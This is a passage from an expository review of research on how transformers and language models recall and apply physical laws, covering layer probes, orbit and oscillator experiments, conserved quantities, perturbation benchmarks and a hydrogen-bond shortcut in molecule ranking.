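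### Looking for separate layers

A transformer would be more literally like a database if it recalled laws in some layers and applied them in others. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) conclude that knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. The meaning of this conclusion depends on how they measured knowledge and reasoning. They had 15 models answer questions immediately and used the accuracy as a measure of knowledge retrieval. They then had the models write out their reasoning and treated the change in accuracy as the contribution of reasoning.

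On the exam-style benchmark MMLU, reasoning in this sense raised accuracy by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 3.0 in political science. Reasoning can lower a score because a model sometimes abandons a correct first answer. Llama's 1-billion-parameter model abandoned 53% of its correct first answers, while the 70-billion-parameter model abandoned 7%.

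These figures are useful, but the subtraction doesn't separate recall from reasoning. A model can combine steps within one forward pass, as Claude did when it got from Dallas to Austin, so an immediate answer may already involve reasoning. Written reasoning can also bring up stored facts, so part of the gain may come from better recall. A layer that matters more for the gain than for the immediate answers is therefore not necessarily a reasoning layer.

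Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place tasks on a continuum in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, from those that mostly require recalling a fact to those that mostly require transforming information through steps such as inference or calculation. The ball problem would fall in between. The researchers scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks, but examined the internal states of only one to three models, depending on the measurement, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

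In the lowest layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of near-zero entries in the vector at the end of the prompt varied from benchmark to benchmark. When the researchers ended every prompt with the same word, "Answer:", the share varied less and the benchmarks' ranking changed a great deal, so the original variation was not a reliable sign of different kinds of processing. With or without that ending, the share did not differ significantly between knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks.

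Probes gave a clearer contrast. Before the models began to answer, a probe could identify the correct option more reliably on two factual benchmarks than on one logic benchmark and one mathematics benchmark. On the factual benchmarks, its accuracy rose through the middle and later layers. Models often extract a fact later than the layers that supply it, and may spread a single fact over several layers, so this rise is consistent with the claim that knowledge is stored in lower layers.

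Wang and colleagues also compared the model's internal state after a correct answer with its state after a wrong one. The two states were more alike in logic and mathematics than in factual questions. This might be because the answers are worded more alike. Wrong options in mathematics often resemble the right one, as "14 m/s" resembles "20 m/s", whereas the names of two unrelated diseases look quite different. A similarity score also can't show which part of a state the model uses, or whether it uses the difference at all. The researchers did no patching, layer removal or causal tracing, and they describe their results as associations.

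Removing layers (pruning) is an intervention, but its results are also ambiguous. If accuracy falls without layer 25, that layer might store a law, apply one, or only keep the vector in a form that layer 26 can process. If accuracy doesn't fall, another layer may have compensated for its removal.

Pruning could make recalling a law and applying it look like separate abilities even if they aren't, because longer tasks depend on more layers, whatever those layers do. Suppose a model needs only its first 10 layers to complete "the formula for kinetic energy is" but its first 30 to solve a problem with that formula. Removing layer 25 would then impair only its ability to solve the problem. Layer 25 would look like a reasoning layer, although the model might use it to recall a second formula.

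A better experiment would be to prune a layer, then test the model on the same problems with and without v² = 2gh in the prompt. If the layer serves only recall, pruning it should lower accuracy on the problems without the formula but not on those with it. Pruning a layer that serves only application should lower accuracy on both, but the model should still be able to recite the formula when asked.

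For now, the better evidence that recalling a law and applying it are separate abilities comes from models' behaviour. In both layer studies, knowledge improves more consistently with model size than reasoning does. Yang and colleagues' result is less secure, because a model that already answers 80% of questions immediately has little room to improve by reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, asking for written reasoning raised the reasoning scores of 14 of the 16 models but the knowledge scores of only 9, and the overall change in knowledge was not significant.

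That last result may be compatible with the finding that training on long solutions improves recall, though the two seem to conflict. Science problems, unlike simple factual questions, often don't name what the model has to recall, and working through the situation may help it recall the relevant fact.

### When the prompt and the weights disagree

All of the supply experiments depend on the model using the law given in the prompt. But the model's weights still hold the version it learned in training, and both versions can influence the answer.

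*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined what determines whether GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B recall a fact or copy a false one from the prompt. Each prompt stated something false and then repeated the sentence without its last word, as in "The iPhone was developed by Google. The iPhone was developed by". The model could copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its weights. The researchers traced the scores of both words through the network and found that attention in the later layers had the most influence on which word the model predicted. Some attention heads raised the score of the copied word. Others favoured the stored fact, mainly by lowering the copied word's score rather than raising the true word's. Changing how strongly a few heads attended to the false word could change the prediction.

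In these models, recall from the weights and copying from the prompt both happen at the same position and partly in the same kind of component, whereas a program either queries its database or doesn't. But copying "Google" takes one step, while the model has to use a false law in a calculation before the law affects the answer.

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), by Feng, Chen and colleagues, examines multi-step reasoning when the supplied knowledge conflicts with what the model has stored. Wang and colleagues summarise it as showing that models can fail because they don't properly take in the supplied knowledge, or because they reason incorrectly afterwards even when the knowledge is available. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that models sometimes rely on what they have stored even when the prompt contains everything they need.

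In physics, a false formula in the prompt, such as the v² = 8gh suggested earlier for the written working, could distinguish these failures. A model that still writes "v² = 2gh" has failed to adopt the new law. One that writes "v² = 8gh = 1,600" for the 20 m fall but answers 20 m/s instead of 40 m/s has adopted the law but failed to carry it through to the answer.

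## Transformers that predict motion without being given a formula

The large language models discussed so far learned from text that contains the laws of physics. That text may include v² = 2gh thousands of times, so it is hard to tell how a model would answer a question about a falling ball without the formula. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers to predict the next position of a moving object from its previous positions. The training data contains no formulas, so any physics the network learns must come from the positions.

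### A mass on a spring

The simplest case is a mass that bounces on a spring, which physicists call a simple harmonic oscillator. Let x be its position, v its velocity, ω its natural frequency and γ the strength of the damping. The motion obeys

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −ω²x − 2γv

Each rate of change is just x and v multiplied by constants and added together, so the system is linear. If z stands for the pair (x, v) and A for the 2 × 2 matrix of constants, with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², −2γ), both equations fit into one:

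dz/dt = Az

A linear system has an exact rule for jumping ahead by a time Δt:

z(t + Δt) = e^(AΔt) z(t)

Here e^(AΔt), the matrix exponential, is another 2 × 2 matrix. For ω = 2 radians per second, no damping and a step of 0.5 s, the rule is

new x = 0.540x + 0.421v

new v = −1.683x + 0.540v

A mass released from rest at x = 1 is therefore at 0.540 after half a second, with a velocity of −1.683. Applying the same four numbers again gives its position after one second, −0.416, and its velocity, −1.819.

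Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, investigated whether transformers use this rule. They trained 25 small models, each with one to five layers and a single attention head, on 5,000 sequences of positions and velocities from undamped motion. The frequency and time step varied between sequences, and the models had to infer their effect from the earlier points. The models predicted the next point accurately, even at frequencies outside the training range.

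The researchers compared the matrix exponential with two other methods. One of them, the Taylor expansion, uses the first few terms of the series

e^(AΔt) = 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …

where 1 stands for the matrix that changes nothing. Stopping after the cubic term puts the mass at 0.5 after half a second, which is close to 0.540. For a step of 2.5 s, which the training data also allowed, it gives −11.5 when the right answer is 0.284. The linear multistep method combines positions, velocities and their rates of change from several past moments, and it too is accurate only for short steps.

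Each method needs its own matrix as an intermediate result, and the researchers set four criteria for deciding which method a model uses. A probe should be able to read the method's matrix from the model's internal states. Models that represent the matrix better should also predict better. The matrix should account for most of the variation in some internal state, since that variation would otherwise be unexplained. Changing the matrix inside the model should change the prediction as the method implies. The table gives the results without damping, with the first three rows on a scale from 0 to 1.

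| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe can read the matrix | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Link between representing it well and predicting well | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variation in an internal state that it explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Models that beat guessing after the intervention | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last row, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced an internal state with one rebuilt from the matrix alone and let the model finish its prediction. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still did better than guessing. That is a weak standard, but the errors were also about ten times smaller than with the other two methods. In a stricter test on two of the models, the researchers calculated the matrix for a different time step before rebuilding the state. The models then predicted the motion much as if their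 data had used the new time step, and this again worked best with the matrix exponential.

The other methods' scores may be a by-product of the model encoding the exponential e^(AΔt). These methods' matrices appear in the exponential's series, so a model that encodes the exponential will seem to encode them too. When the researchers generated artificial internal states from the exponential alone, the other methods got similar scores on the first and third criteria.

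The interventions could easily have missed a method that a model uses. The researchers developed their criteria on an easier task, in which a model is given pairs of numbers related by y = wx and has to predict the next y. The natural intermediate value is w, but changing it had the intended effect in only 4 of 25 models. A model could also predict y₂ without computing w, by multiplying y₁ by x₂/x₁ instead of multiplying x₂ by w = y₁/x₁.

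These results fit a learned procedure better than a recalled textbook formula, although the two are similar in this case. The textbook formula for position is x₀ cos ωt + (v₀/ω) sin ωt, and the matrix contains the same cosines and sines for a single step (0.540 is the cosine of 1 radian). But a model can find the matrix without any trigonometry. In the example, the move from (1, 0) to (0.540, −1.683) gives the first column directly, and the next move lets the model work out the second. The experiment is good evidence that the models use the matrix, but it doesn't show how they obtain it or whether they represent ω separately.

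The evidence was much weaker for damped motion. The matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in any internal state, about the same as the multistep method, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter. The models may have used some other method. The damped data had shorter time steps, which make approximate methods more accurate, and motion that dies away is easier to predict.

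Even so, transformers trained only on underdamped motion, where the mass swings as it settles, could also predict overdamped motion, where it settles without swinging. Textbooks give different formulas for the two cases, and only the underdamped one contains sines and cosines, but the equation dz/dt = Az covers both. So the models had probably learned a procedure that works in either case, even if nobody has identified it.

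### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Predicting the motion of planets is a harder test because gravity is not linear. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from its elliptical orbit, but could not explain why the orbit was an ellipse. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

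A 109-million-parameter transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, predicted new orbits almost perfectly. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

They developed a test called an inductive bias probe to find out what lay behind these predictions. A few examples never determine the right answer for every other case, so any learner must fill the gaps, and its inductive bias is its tendency to fill them in a particular way. A physicist who sees a few moments of an orbit fills the gaps using masses, positions and velocities. If the transformer has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should use these quantities too when it learns a new task from a few examples.

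The researchers created 100 small data sets. Each one paired 100 moments from various orbits with numbers, which they calculated from the Newtonian quantities by a simple rule. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each data set and had it predict the numbers for other moments. For any two moments a and b, they then measured how similar the predictions were:

I(a, b) = −average of [m_D(a) − m_D(b)]²

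Here m_D(a) is the prediction for moment a after training on data set D, and the average covers all the data sets. Two moments with nearly the same masses, positions and velocities should get nearly the same predictions, whatever the rule was. The baseline was a simple model that received these quantities directly. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar predictions for physically very different moments and different predictions for similar ones.

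Next, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force itself, which follows

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions implied. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance at all. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies from the most similar known cases, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

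Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because all five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and a search for formulas will find a different one each time if the predictions are bad. The results therefore don't establish that the model contains five other laws, though they do show that it did not learn Newton's law from this task.

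A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, just as the ball's mass has no effect on its speed. The model therefore can't infer the mass from the positions, which might also make the test seem unfair. To address this, the researchers supplied the true force at two moments of every test orbit. Only the distance changes within an orbit, so the model could have calculated the remaining forces from those two values and the inverse-square rule. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and its predictions implied F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

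A likely explanation is that the model learned only what its original task required. The researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Sequence models trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal move, but when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often made mistakes. Many of the incorrect boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Predicting the next move doesn't require telling such boards apart, just as predicting positions doesn't directly require calculating forces.

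A small test gave three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, data from five solar systems. For each system, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet relative to its sun and the gravitational force at ten of them, but it called the forces only "outcomes". The models had to predict the force at the other positions, and most of their predictions were poor.

These models could surely state Newton's law if asked, and the task is easy for anyone who recognises the law. In the published example prompt, multiplying the outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 at each of the first two known points. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing outcome. The test is too small and too old to support many conclusions about current models, but it is a clear case of models that can state a law but don't apply it when nothing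 in the prompt names the quantity.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued that Vafa and colleagues' transformer failed because of how it was built and trained. They added three constraints, none of which mentions gravity.

The first concerns how the model receives positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the model has to learn which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained model, they could recover a bin's coordinate from its vector only roughly (R² = 0.86, where 1 is perfect). A circular orbit in space became a blurred cloud in these vectors. Without accurate positions, a model can hardly calculate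 the distances it needs to work out forces.

On a simpler set of waves, they measured how the error in this map depends on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. They solved this by dropping the bins and giving the model coordinates as continuous numbers.

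That created another problem, because a model predicting many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, and small errors in continuous numbers soon grow. Some of the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. The second constraint was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with imperfect input. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data tested.

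These two changes improved the predictions, but the model still did not learn Newton's law. With the last 100 positions as input, it learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. Probes could read the length, width and orientation of the ellipse from the model's internal states almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9).

The third constraint limited the input to the last two positions, and the pattern reversed. Probes now read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). It is easy to see why two positions favour force. For short time steps, Newton's law gives

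next = 2 × current − previous − GMΔt² × current/r³

where GM sets the strength of the sun's pull. Let GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, and let the planet be at (1, 0) after being at (0.980, −0.199). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04 in the first coordinate, to (0.980, 0.199), which keeps it on a circle of radius 1. A model that sees only two positions has too little information to draw the ellipse directly through past points, so it has to supply the effect of gravity itself.

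However, this equation also makes the probe results less impressive, because it can be rearranged to give the force as a simple sum of the previous, current and next positions. If a network's internal state contains the two positions it received and an accurate prediction of the third, a linear probe may find the components of the force whether or not the network used them to make the prediction. Liu and colleagues, who used linear probes, acknowledge that these reveal only implicit knowledge.

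Their solution also depends on the data. Every orbit in their training set had the same GM, so the model could learn a single value. In Vafa and colleagues' solar systems, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly a particular star pulls, so a model limited to two positions could not predict those orbits accurately.

The experiment shows that a model's design strongly affects which description of the same motion it learns. It gives no reason to expect models to learn force on their own, because the models with long inputs predicted the orbits more accurately. Training rewards accurate predictions, and fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points.

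### When a model uses a conserved quantity

Finding the force or the energy in a model with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested this for conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves, such as the total energy of a pendulum without friction.

They trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current angle and speed. It wasn't a transformer, but they later repeated the test on one. A linear probe read the energy from the network's internal state perfectly. The researchers then took a second state of the pendulum, with a different energy, and copied only its energy value into the first:

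h′ = h + û(û·h₂ − û·h)

Here h and h₂ are the two internal states, and û is the direction along which the probe reads energy. The correlation between the change in energy and the resulting change in the network's output was −0.01, so the network represented the energy but did not seem to use it.

This makes sense, because the current angle and speed already determine the next ones. Similarly, a model given a falling ball's height and speed at one moment can calculate them for the next from g alone, without using energy. Energy helps with a different question, such as how fast the ball will be moving after falling 20 m, because it removes the need to calculate the moments in between.

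Liao and Cao then kept the pendulum network's internal states fixed and trained a new output on them to predict how far the pendulum would swing before turning back. This distance depends only on the pendulum's energy. Copying the energy value now changed the answer as expected, with a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a conserved quantity.

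The pendulum test doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the original network did not begin to use energy. The researchers added a new component and trained it to calculate something that depends on energy, so that component could hardly have ignored the energy direction. Their simulation of waves is a better example. They trained one network to predict the next state and another on a target related to energy. A probe for energy reached an R² of only 0.13 in the first network but 0.99 in the second. In that case, the training objective determined whether the network represented energy clearly.

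Energy was also readable but unused in several other tests, including ones with an electrical circuit, orbits under gravity, and a transformer that received a series of past states. The same was true in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained to simulate fluids. Because these models often store several copies of a quantity, Liao and Cao also replaced up to 16 directions at once, and the energy remained unused.

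Copying the value of linear momentum, by contrast, changed the next-state prediction, but that doesn't show that the model used momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, and the model's output includes the velocities, so changing one changes the other. The force in Liu and colleagues' two-position model may be similar, because it too is close to a simple sum of the model's inputs and output.

The researchers also argue that their measure predicts which models will fail on unfamiliar data. They trained twelve models on a task that a misleading shortcut could solve, and a probe found the relevant quantity perfectly in all twelve. Six relied on the shortcut and got only 14% of the answers right when it stopped working, while the other six got all of them right. The measure separated the two groups, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. A high correlation is almost guaranteed with two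 such distinct groups, so testing models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees would be more informative.

### Testing a law over its whole range

A model that uses a law in one test may not follow it in others. The law v² = 2gh holds for a fall of 2 cm and for one of 200 m, as long as g hardly changes and air resistance is negligible. A model that has learned the law should therefore follow it at all such heights, not only those in exercises. Chen and colleagues applied this standard in the radar experiment described earlier by scaling a walking person's speed and checking whether the frequency in the model's output scaled with it.

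The scaling factor, α, ranged from −1.16 to 1.16, and a negative value reverses the direction of motion. In simplified form, the researchers scored the model by

M = 1 − Σ[m(α) − α]² / Σα²

where m(α) is the factor by which the frequency in the model's output actually changed. A perfect match gives 1, and the model scored 0.988. It also passed a test of what the law excludes. Moving sideways relative to the radar should produce almost no Doppler shift, and changing the speed of the sideways motion had little effect on the output.

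When the researchers extended the factors to between −2 and 2, the model no longer followed the law closely. These speeds are beyond both what the radar can measure and what the training data covers, so it is impossible to say which limit caused the failure. The half of the network the researchers had identified as responsible for the Doppler response also deviated from the law earlier for reversed motion than for forward motion, so other components may help handle the change of direction.

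The input contained only positions, so the model had to calculate velocities. Before attention compared different moments, a probe recovered almost no information about velocity (R² = 0.019). Probes of single attention heads in the identified part of the model reached an R² of at most 0.213, but the heads together reached 0.761. Patching the attention patterns, which determine the moments a head reads from, restored much more of the response than patching the information the heads copied.

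Chen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates velocity by comparing positions at two moments, and chooses moments further apart when the person is moving slowly. An engineer might well do the same with noisy measurements. This interpretation of the patching results doesn't fully describe the calculation, and it concerns one linear law in a small network. But it illustrates how a model could follow a law closely through a procedure that the formula doesn't specify.

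### A language model forecasts three masses

The experiments described so far mostly used networks trained only on physical data. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave a similar task to Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model, without training it further. They simulated three masses connected by springs and wrote the masses' positions as text. The prompt described the system and then listed the positions at between 32 and 512 past time steps. For each of the next 32 steps, the researchers supplied the positions of the first two masses and the model predicted the position of the third.

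With a history of 32 moments, the model often captured only the rough shape of the oscillation, but longer histories helped it match the timing and size of the swings. The researchers measured the forecasts' accuracy by combining the errors in position and velocity, because a forecast that settles near the average position can miss the oscillation entirely and still have only a moderate position error.

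They then looked for energy in the model's internal states just before it wrote each position. They correlated each entry in the residual stream with several physical quantities, including kinetic, potential and total energy. Another was the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy and from which physicists can derive the equations of motion. Correlations with the Lagrangian were fairly weak in the early layers, grew towards the middle of the network, then levelled off or declined slightly. Correlations with energy became stronger as the history grew longer.

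But a correlation with total energy could have a simpler explanation. Without friction, total energy stays constant during a run and can vary only between runs. Runs with more energy have larger swings, so an entry that tracks the size of the swings would correlate with energy even if the model never combined positions and velocities into an energy. A correlation with the Lagrangian is more informative because the Lagrangian changes from moment to moment.

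Song and colleagues used gradients to test whether the energy signal contributes to the forecast. A gradient measures how much the predicted number would change if an internal state changed very slightly. The directions that correlated more strongly with energy also had more influence on the prediction by this measure. There was no such pattern for displacement, the position relative to rest, which the model can read directly from the prompt. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the energy signal isn't just numerical information copied from the input.

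This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but weaker than an intervention would give. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a whole energy value could have a quite different effect. A direction may also influence the forecast because it tracks the size of the swings. Researchers could next use Liao and Cao's method to copy the energy value from one run into another and check whether the third mass then moves as it would in a system with that energy.

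The researchers also compared successful forecasts with ones that failed drastically, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the model's predictions become part of its input. If a failed forecast settles at a nearly constant position, the model then reads a series of nearly constant numbers, whereas in a successful run it reads an oscillation. Its internal states would then differ for reasons unrelated to energy. A fairer comparison would give the model identical text up to the point where the researchers record its states.

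### From number sequences to problems in words

These experiments don't show that a language model solves a written physics problem in a similar way, because the two tasks provide very different information. If the ball's fall were given as a number sequence, with one measurement every half second, the distances in metres would be 0, 1.25, 5, 11.25 and 20. The gaps between them are 1.25, 3.75, 6.25 and 8.75, each 2.5 larger than the one before. The next gap must be 11.25, so the next distance is 31.25 m. A model could continue the sequence correctly without using g, energy or the fact that the numbers describe a fall.

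The written problem contains no such pattern, so the model has to supply the relation between height and speed itself. In the sequence, the earlier numbers already reflect the effect of gravity, and the model only has to continue the pattern. The oscillator models could also obtain their matrix from the earlier numbers in their sequences.

The written problem also requires the model to choose a law. Each small transformer learned a single kind of system, so the same law applied to every example. Buehler's materials problems, described earlier, are closer to the written problem because they were also in words, although his prompts may have included the laws.

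The questions also differ, because the networks mostly predicted the next moment, which can be done without using energy, whereas textbook problems often require an end result that is easy to find using energy. If Liao and Cao are right about the role of the objective, a language model trained on many such problems might use energy even though a network trained on trajectories does not. Judging by the trajectory evidence alone could therefore lead us to underestimate what language models learn about conserved quantities.

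On the other hand, it could overestimate how well they apply a law, because a small network is trained on thousands of examples of one system. The three language models that failed to recognise an inverse-square law in a list of numbers had almost certainly been trained on many descriptions of it. Being able to state the law did not enable them to find it in data. Continuing a trajectory and solving a problem in words may be just as separate.

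Song and colleagues' set-up could help to test this, because a language model can attempt both tasks. Researchers could give it a series of positions for a mass on a spring with ω = 2, and a written problem asking where a mass with ω = 3, released from rest at x = 1, will be after half a second. The correct answer is 0.071. If patching in a state from the series changed the written answer to 0.540, the position for ω = 2, the two tasks would share at least part of a mechanism. The series should have a different starting point, so that the model can't copy 0.540 from it.

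## Whether models reuse solutions or apply general procedures

Patching requires access to a model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for the strongest commercial models. They can still change the problem and check whether the answer changes as physics requires. This test gives less evidence about the mechanism than patching does, but it works on any model and can show that an answer was memorised.

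A model could reuse an old solution by recalling a memorised answer, such as 20 m/s for a fall of 20 m, or by following a memorised template, which is a worked solution with gaps for the numbers. A template can handle any height, but it gives a wrong answer when the problem needs a different solution. A general procedure should keep working as long as the problem contains the necessary information.

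### What each change should reveal

The table shows what the four accounts predict for changed versions of the ball problem. The correct speed is 27.2 m/s if the fall is 37 m. It is still 20 m/s if a diver replaces the ball or the problem mentions a tree 45 m away. The last row changes the law so that objects accelerate at 10 m/s² for each kilogram of mass. The 3 kg ball accelerates at 30 m/s² and lands at √(2 × 30 × 20) ≈ 34.6 m/s. Because mass no longer cancels, a 7 kg ball would land at 52.9 m/s.

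| Change | Textbook law | Heuristics | Learned procedure | Written working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 37 m | 27.2 m/s, or a slip in the arithmetic | A plausible speed, such as 25 m/s | Close to 27.2 m/s | Right with working, less reliable without |
| A diver, not a ball | 20 m/s | 20 m/s if the wording is familiar | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| A tree 45 m away | 20 m/s | Possibly drawn towards 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s unless the 45 gets into the working |
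| 10 m/s² per kilogram | 34.6 m/s or 20 m/s | 20 m/s, or a guess above it | Close to 34.6 m/s | 34.6 m/s if the model writes a = 30 m/s² |

The textbook account allows either of two answers under the altered law, depending on which textbook formula the model recalls. A model that recalls v² = 2gh and keeps g = 10 gets 20 m/s. One that recalls v² = 2as, which holds for any constant acceleration a over a distance s, gets 34.6 m/s. So a model can pass this test by recalling a more general law, without inventing one.

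Several accounts also predict the same answer in most rows. A model whose accuracy stays high under all these changes probably hasn't memorised the answers, but it could still be using a law, a good set of heuristics or a procedure of its own. For example, the small transformer described at the start judged logical formulas almost perfectly with a method few people would have expected.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

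GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark from Apple, made this kind of test well known by changing the names and numbers in school maths problems. In one version, accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, takes this as a sign that models depend more on matching symbols than on deriving answers. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) argues that GSM-Symbolic changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a drop in accuracy.

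Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ABench-Physics*, tested 15 models on 100 physics problems and three variations of each, in which a program changed the numbers but kept the physics the same. All 15 models did worse on the variations, by 22.5 points on average. OpenAI's o3 fell from 79% to 51%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 75% to 53%. The researchers conclude that models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

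The scoring makes this conclusion doubtful. A model got credit for a changed problem only if it solved every variation. Suppose a model always uses the right method but makes a random slip 10% of the time. It would score 90% on the original problems and about 73% on the changed ones (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), a drop of 17 points without any memorisation. If it slipped 25% of the time, its score would fall from 75% to 42%, which is worse than Gemini did. This calculation doesn't rule out memorisation, because it treats errors as independent, but some problems are too hard for a model. Separate scores for each variation would help settle the question.

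*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses a fairer comparison on 677 pairs of school maths problems. One problem in each pair has different names or writes its numbers differently ("60 percent" for "60%"), and the study counts a flip when a model solves the original but not the changed version:

flip = 1 if f(q) = a\* and f(q′) ≠ a\*, otherwise 0

Here q is the original problem, q′ the changed one, f the model's answer and a\* the correct answer. Random slips should also produce cases where the model solves only the changed version, so it would be useful to count flips in both directions. If the model has no advantage on the original problem, the two kinds should be about equally common.

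The drop can be small when researchers simply average accuracy over the changed problems. In *EngiBench* (2025), small changes to the wording or numbers of engineering problems lowered average accuracy from 82.9% to 81.5%. The drop in ABench-Physics was much larger, but the two benchmarks used different problems and models as well as different scoring.

New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a model could use the right law on both versions of a problem and get only the original right. ABench-Physics accepts answers within 1%, which allows for rounding but not for larger arithmetic errors. Also giving the model the bare expression, as in the control described earlier, would show whether the arithmetic caused the failure.

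Models may also make errors because they misread the problem. When *EngiBench* rewrote its problems as abstract mathematics, average accuracy rose to 89.4%, compared with 85.5% when it supplied formulas, constants and unit conversions. Turning a description into equations seems to have caused more errors than unfamiliar numbers did. But the rewriting also removed some of the physics, including the choice of law.

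Irrelevant numbers cause more errors than irrelevant words. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added sentences to maths problems. When the sentences contained numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had the best initial score, fell from 94.1% to 67.3%. Other open models lost far more, while commercial models were more robust. When the sentences contained no numbers, more than half of the models lost only 2% to 10%. This looks like a failure to match numbers to symbols, which can happen whether a model uses a template or a law. For example, a model that recalls v² = 2gh correctly will still get 30 m/s if it substitutes the 45 m distance to the tree for h.

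Another way to prevent memorised answers is to write new problems. *PHYBench* (2025) contains 500 original physics problems that require a formula as the answer, so a model can't answer with a remembered number. According to Zhang, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36.9% of them right and human experts 61.9%. However, these problems have no familiar versions to compare them with, and a model may fail simply because they are hard.

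All of these physics and engineering scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The leading models have improved a lot since then, and the same changes may affect them much less. More recent tests are of other kinds.

### A shortcut in the newest models

Researchers can expose a heuristic without changing any law by finding cases where the heuristic and the law disagree. Semakin, Losev and colleagues did this with the shapes of molecules in *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (September 2026). A molecule can twist into different shapes, called conformers, without changing its atoms or bonds. Conformers with lower energy are more stable.

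The researchers gave 28 models the atomic coordinates of 30 conformers for each of 27 molecules and asked for a ranking by stability. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The score covers only pairs with a clear difference in energy. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0, and a reversed one −1. Models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly ranked at random. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67, which corresponds to about 84% of pairs in the right order, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61. GFN-FF, a standard approximate method for calculating such energies, scored 0.72.

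The models had evidently learned to count hydrogen bonds and prefer the conformer with more of them, so their overall results overstate their grasp of the physics. Hydrogen bonds are attractions between a hydrogen atom and certain other atoms nearby, and they usually make a shape more stable. In 805 pairs, one conformer had more of them, and in 715 of these pairs (89%) it was the more stable one. Many recent models got nearly all of the 715 right. On the 90 exceptions, even GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72, which means it put about 86% of them in the wrong order.

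Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because Semakin and colleagues rotated the coordinates, and models that tried to recall the published energies did so inaccurately. Counting hydrogen bonds doesn't fully explain the results either. The newest models also did well on the 2,997 pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, where GPT-6 Astra matched GFN-FF. The study shows how a model can combine a crude rule with something better, and how an overall score hides the use of the crude rule when that rule is right nine times out of ten.

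Semakin and colleagues found that, among pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, models were more accurate for molecules whose explanations mentioned hydrogen bonds often, but they still had difficulty with molecules governed by ring strain. Chemists have a precise concept of a hydrogen bond but no equally precise way to describe the combined effect of many small strains, so the researchers suggest that models inherit the strengths and gaps of scientific language.

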